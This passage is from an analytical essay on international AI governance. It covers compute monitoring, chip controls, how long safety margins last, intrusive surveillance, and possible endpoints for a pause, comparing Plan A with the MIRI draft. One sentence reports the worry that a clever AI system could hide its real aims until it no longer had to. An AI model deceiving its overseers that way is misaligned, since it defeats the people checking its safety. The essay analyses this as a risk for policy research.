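Governments could set more than one task and gain time in stages, as long as each improvement arrived before the last one ran out. At threefold yearly progress, inspectors would need another hundredfold gain every 4.2 years, and at 60-fold, every 13 months.

Repeated improvements in detection soon run into the third step of the argument. Suppose the largest cluster inspectors could miss at first is 1,000 H100s. After one hundredfold improvement, it would be ten H100s, and after two, a tenth of one H100, which is roughly a gaming computer. After a third, inspectors would be able to detect computing power on the scale of a phone. Well before then, the regime would be monitoring households rather than an industry.

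Controls built into every new chip are the best counterexample to the claim that a bounded AI task only gains time. If these controls blocked unapproved training runs, a hidden project would have to rely on older chips, which might wear out after about five years. If the controls took 18 months to four years to develop, as Ansari estimates for on-chip meters, most of the old chips would be gone after six and a half to nine years.

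With a safety margin of 1,000 and threefold yearly progress, a regime lasts 6.3 years, so it would fail slightly before the old chips wore out. An AI that cut the design stage to a few months could shorten the wait to little more than five years, and the old chips would then wear out before the regime failed. With sixfold yearly progress, the regime lasts only 3.9 years, which is too short even if the design stage took no time.

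This depends on a rough guess about how long chips last, and a careful cheat could keep unused spares. A government with its own chip factory might also leave the controls out of its chips. If algorithms kept improving, the controls would eventually have to cover ordinary processors as well as AI chips. The controls would give inspectors fewer things to look for, but someone would still have to watch the factories.

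In the discussion of Plan A with the AI Futures Project, a reader suggested that hidden chip stocks could shrink for other reasons too. Owners may sell chips to a buy-back programme, new managers may reverse the decision to hide them, and employees may disclose them. If these losses and ordinary wear halved the hidden stock every three years, they would offset algorithmic progress of about 1.26-fold a year, and the safety margin would stop shrinking. All central estimates of recent progress are much faster than that, but a regime that also slows research can last without ever-better detection.

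### How intrusive monitoring could become

Bostrom examines the extreme case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Of the millions of people able to make such a weapon, a few would use it, and punishing them afterwards would not help.

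If governments couldn't stop such a technology from spreading, Bostrom thinks they would need extremely effective preventive policing, as well as global governance to stop states from doing the same harm. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. Software would examine the recordings and alert a human officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of the world's economic output.

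Bostrom does not recommend that governments build such a surveillance system now, and he acknowledges that it could help a tyrant. His calculation suggests that money may not limit surveillance for long. AI would remove the other practical limit, the need for people to do the watching. The remaining questions are whether people would accept the system and whether they could trust those in charge.

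Governments have their own reasons to resist monitoring. Daley (2026), in the defence and foreign policy publication War on the Rocks, begins with the 1963 nuclear test ban talks. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban needed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

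AI data centres make the conflict harder to manage, because the same cluster may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. To check a training run, inspectors might need to know how many chips are there, how they are connected and what they are doing. The same information could reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

Daley therefore wants monitoring to be "filterable". Inspectors would receive only the answer to the agreed question, and the inspected country could verify what they had collected and kept. He thinks no one has yet proven that this can work against a determined state.

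Better AI analysis makes the conflict worse. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images and job advertisements. A better AI could also find new secrets in old reports years later. A country that feared this might supply less data, which could undo some of the improvement that the AI was meant to bring to inspections.

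Some bounded tasks reveal more about an inspected country than others. An AI that analyses inspection data extracts more information about the country as it improves. A proof that a meter reports only one total increases confidence in the meter without revealing more, although even a series of totals can reveal some information. Governments should therefore find proofs and simple meters easier to accept than a powerful AI analyst.

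### Candidate endpoints

An endpoint is a lasting condition in which the monitoring regime is no longer needed to prevent catastrophe. The first three candidates below might qualify. If none of them works, the remaining option is permanent monitoring.

| Candidate | What it needs | What a bounded task could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is safe enough to build | Good evidence about how a system will behave, and a reason for everyone to use the safe version | Proofs, tests and experiments |
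| Greater human intelligence | Medical breakthroughs, then decades for people to benefit | The medical research |
| Defences that keep pace with cheap attacks | An advantage for defenders in every dangerous field | Repairs to software; perhaps vaccines and detectors |
| Permanent global monitoring | Public consent and trustworthy officials, indefinitely | Most of the technology |

Plan A's intended endpoint is safe AI. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, Kokotajlo said that a decade of human research would probably not be enough to solve alignment. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could solve it in a few years. That would be a far larger undertaking than using one system for one task. He puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopted Plan A.

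A bounded task also needs a clear finish, and alignment may not have one. Kokotajlo worries most that a clever system could hide its real aims until it no longer had to, so researchers might believe they had finished when they hadn't. Individual pieces of the work are easier to bound. An AI could prove a theorem or build a test for deception, and people could check the result before giving it another task.

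Knowing how to build safe AI would not stop others from building dangerous AI. Safety may require extra money, computing power and time, so a cheat would have a reason to leave it out. Monitoring could end only if safe systems could protect everyone from unsafe ones, or if the safe method required so few extra resources that hardly anyone wanted another.

**Human intelligence enhancement** would let wiser people decide whether to build superintelligence. Several readers asked the AI Futures Project why it had given this so little attention. One argued that choosing to build superintelligence now is like making an irreversible decision while drunk or tired. Another thought that genetic changes before birth would very likely raise the next generation's intelligence by two standard deviations (30 IQ points), and could well raise it by more.

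The AI Futures Project replied that spreading an improvement of three standard deviations to the whole population would take at least about 40 years, even if everything moved very quickly. Enhanced people might also build superintelligence faster, since many of the people building AI today are very clever. Gene editing for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but a researcher who once co-wrote an optimistic article about it said in the same discussion that it needs big breakthroughs first.

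An AI might supply those breakthroughs, but children would still take just as long to grow up. A regime that starts with a margin of 1,000 lasts 30 years only if the margin shrinks by no more than a factor of 1.26 a year. Enhancement is therefore realistic mainly under an agreement that nearly stops algorithmic progress.

Yudkowsky has described a quicker version. A task-limited AI would build a machine to scan human brains, and 50 researchers would then run as software at 10,000 times normal speed, doing 500,000 person-years of work in a year. This would be a single task with an enormous result, but an AI capable of it would probably be dangerous, and the researchers might still fail to solve alignment.

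Defences need to stay ahead of attackers who keep getting better tools. Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that this may be possible because the richest developers will have stronger models than attackers do, but that this advantage shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one would be little use, and anyone can catch up.

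A limit on what AI can add to a task could help either attackers or defenders. If attackers soon reached the limit of what AI could add to a cyberattack, defenders could prepare for that limit once and remain safe. If defensive tools reached their limit first, attackers would catch up and stay dangerous. An endpoint also has to cover the hardest field as well as the easiest, and while finding and fixing flaws in a particular program is a well-bounded task, protecting everyone from every engineered pathogen is not.

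**Permanent monitoring** is the candidate endpoint that bounded tasks could help most, because its technical needs are sensors, secure chips and software to examine the results. It is also the one people have most reason to fear, and it would have to keep working for as long as anyone could build a dangerous AI.

### Whether either plan has a real exit

Supporters of the two main proposals disagree about which has an exit. In an online debate about the MIRI draft, a defender of Plan A said that the draft lacked a good one because it would slow safety research that depends on experiments with capable models. He thought a pause would achieve more if researchers used it to study the strongest AI they could safely control. He also reported that regimes like Plan A often broke down in war games he had taken part in, which is a reason to finish the safety work quickly.

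His opponent doubted that Plan A had more of an exit than MIRI's agreement. MIRI also wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually. Its agreement would create an international body that could change the rules once researchers produced credible safety cases, meaning structured arguments that a particular system is safe. The opponent thought any more specific plan would be make-believe, because the people making the decision would know much more than anyone does today. The defender replied that once such a body began approving more capable systems, the world would in effect be following Plan A.

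Another participant thought the body could deal with exceptions as they arose. If safety researchers were stuck for lack of compute, they could apply for it, and independent experts could check whether they needed it. On this view, Plan A's large programme of AI research would be an exception that needed justification each time.

Leaving the decision until later is reasonable when evidence is likely to improve, and it avoids committing to a date that proves too early. But a procedure for judging safety cases does not produce the safety cases. If the research ban also prevented the necessary experiments, the body could wait for decades without learning enough to act, while hidden projects kept improving. The MIRI draft would be stronger with a funded list of bounded safety tasks and a rule for approving the compute they need.

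Plan A has a programme for producing the evidence, but if alignment were still unsolved in 2040, monitoring would have to continue for as long as the research took. The same is true of MIRI's agreement, but under Plan A far more powerful systems would already be running.

One supporter of a longer halt, who is more relaxed about waiting, told the AI Futures Project that over the next century the world might become more peaceful and democratic by as much as Europe has since 1926. Restarting AI development would be much safer if the great powers of 2126 got on as well as France and Germany do now. He admitted that this depends on the agreement lasting and the trend continuing.

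### If both governments could cheat unseen

The hardest case for any of these plans is an algorithm that can run superintelligence on very little hardware. Under the secrecy rules that one reader of Plan A proposed, both governments would have the algorithm and could run it undetected. Another participant in the AI Futures Project discussion asked what would then keep the agreement in place.

The questioner could think of two answers. Each government might be so convinced of the danger that it would refuse to run the system even if its rival did. That takes much more conviction than signing an agreement, because a government that signs expects the agreement to restrain its rival too. Or everyone might accept that the systems would be switched on, and value the secrecy only for the time it had gained.

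The reader who proposed the secrecy rules chose something close to the second answer. He thought there was a 95% chance that human extinction would follow within three years, even if only the two governments had the algorithm. He meant the rules to delay the algorithm's discovery and had no plan for keeping the agreement stable afterwards.

Others in the discussion disagreed about how far fear would restrain the two governments. One expected both to be too frightened of AI to cheat, and pointed out that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. Another replied that fear would lead them to agree on a lower limit, but each would still gain power by secretly going a little above it.

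Better chip detection would help little at this point, because there would be few chips to detect. A reliable lie detector, which the AI Futures Project thinks people would probably develop during the pause, might help more. It would not become less useful as training became cheaper, since even the smallest government project needs somebody to order it.

But the person giving the order might be a president, who would have to agree to regular questioning by a rival power. The questioner could easily ask about other secrets, so the two governments would have to negotiate the list of questions as carefully as they once negotiated the number of nuclear inspections.
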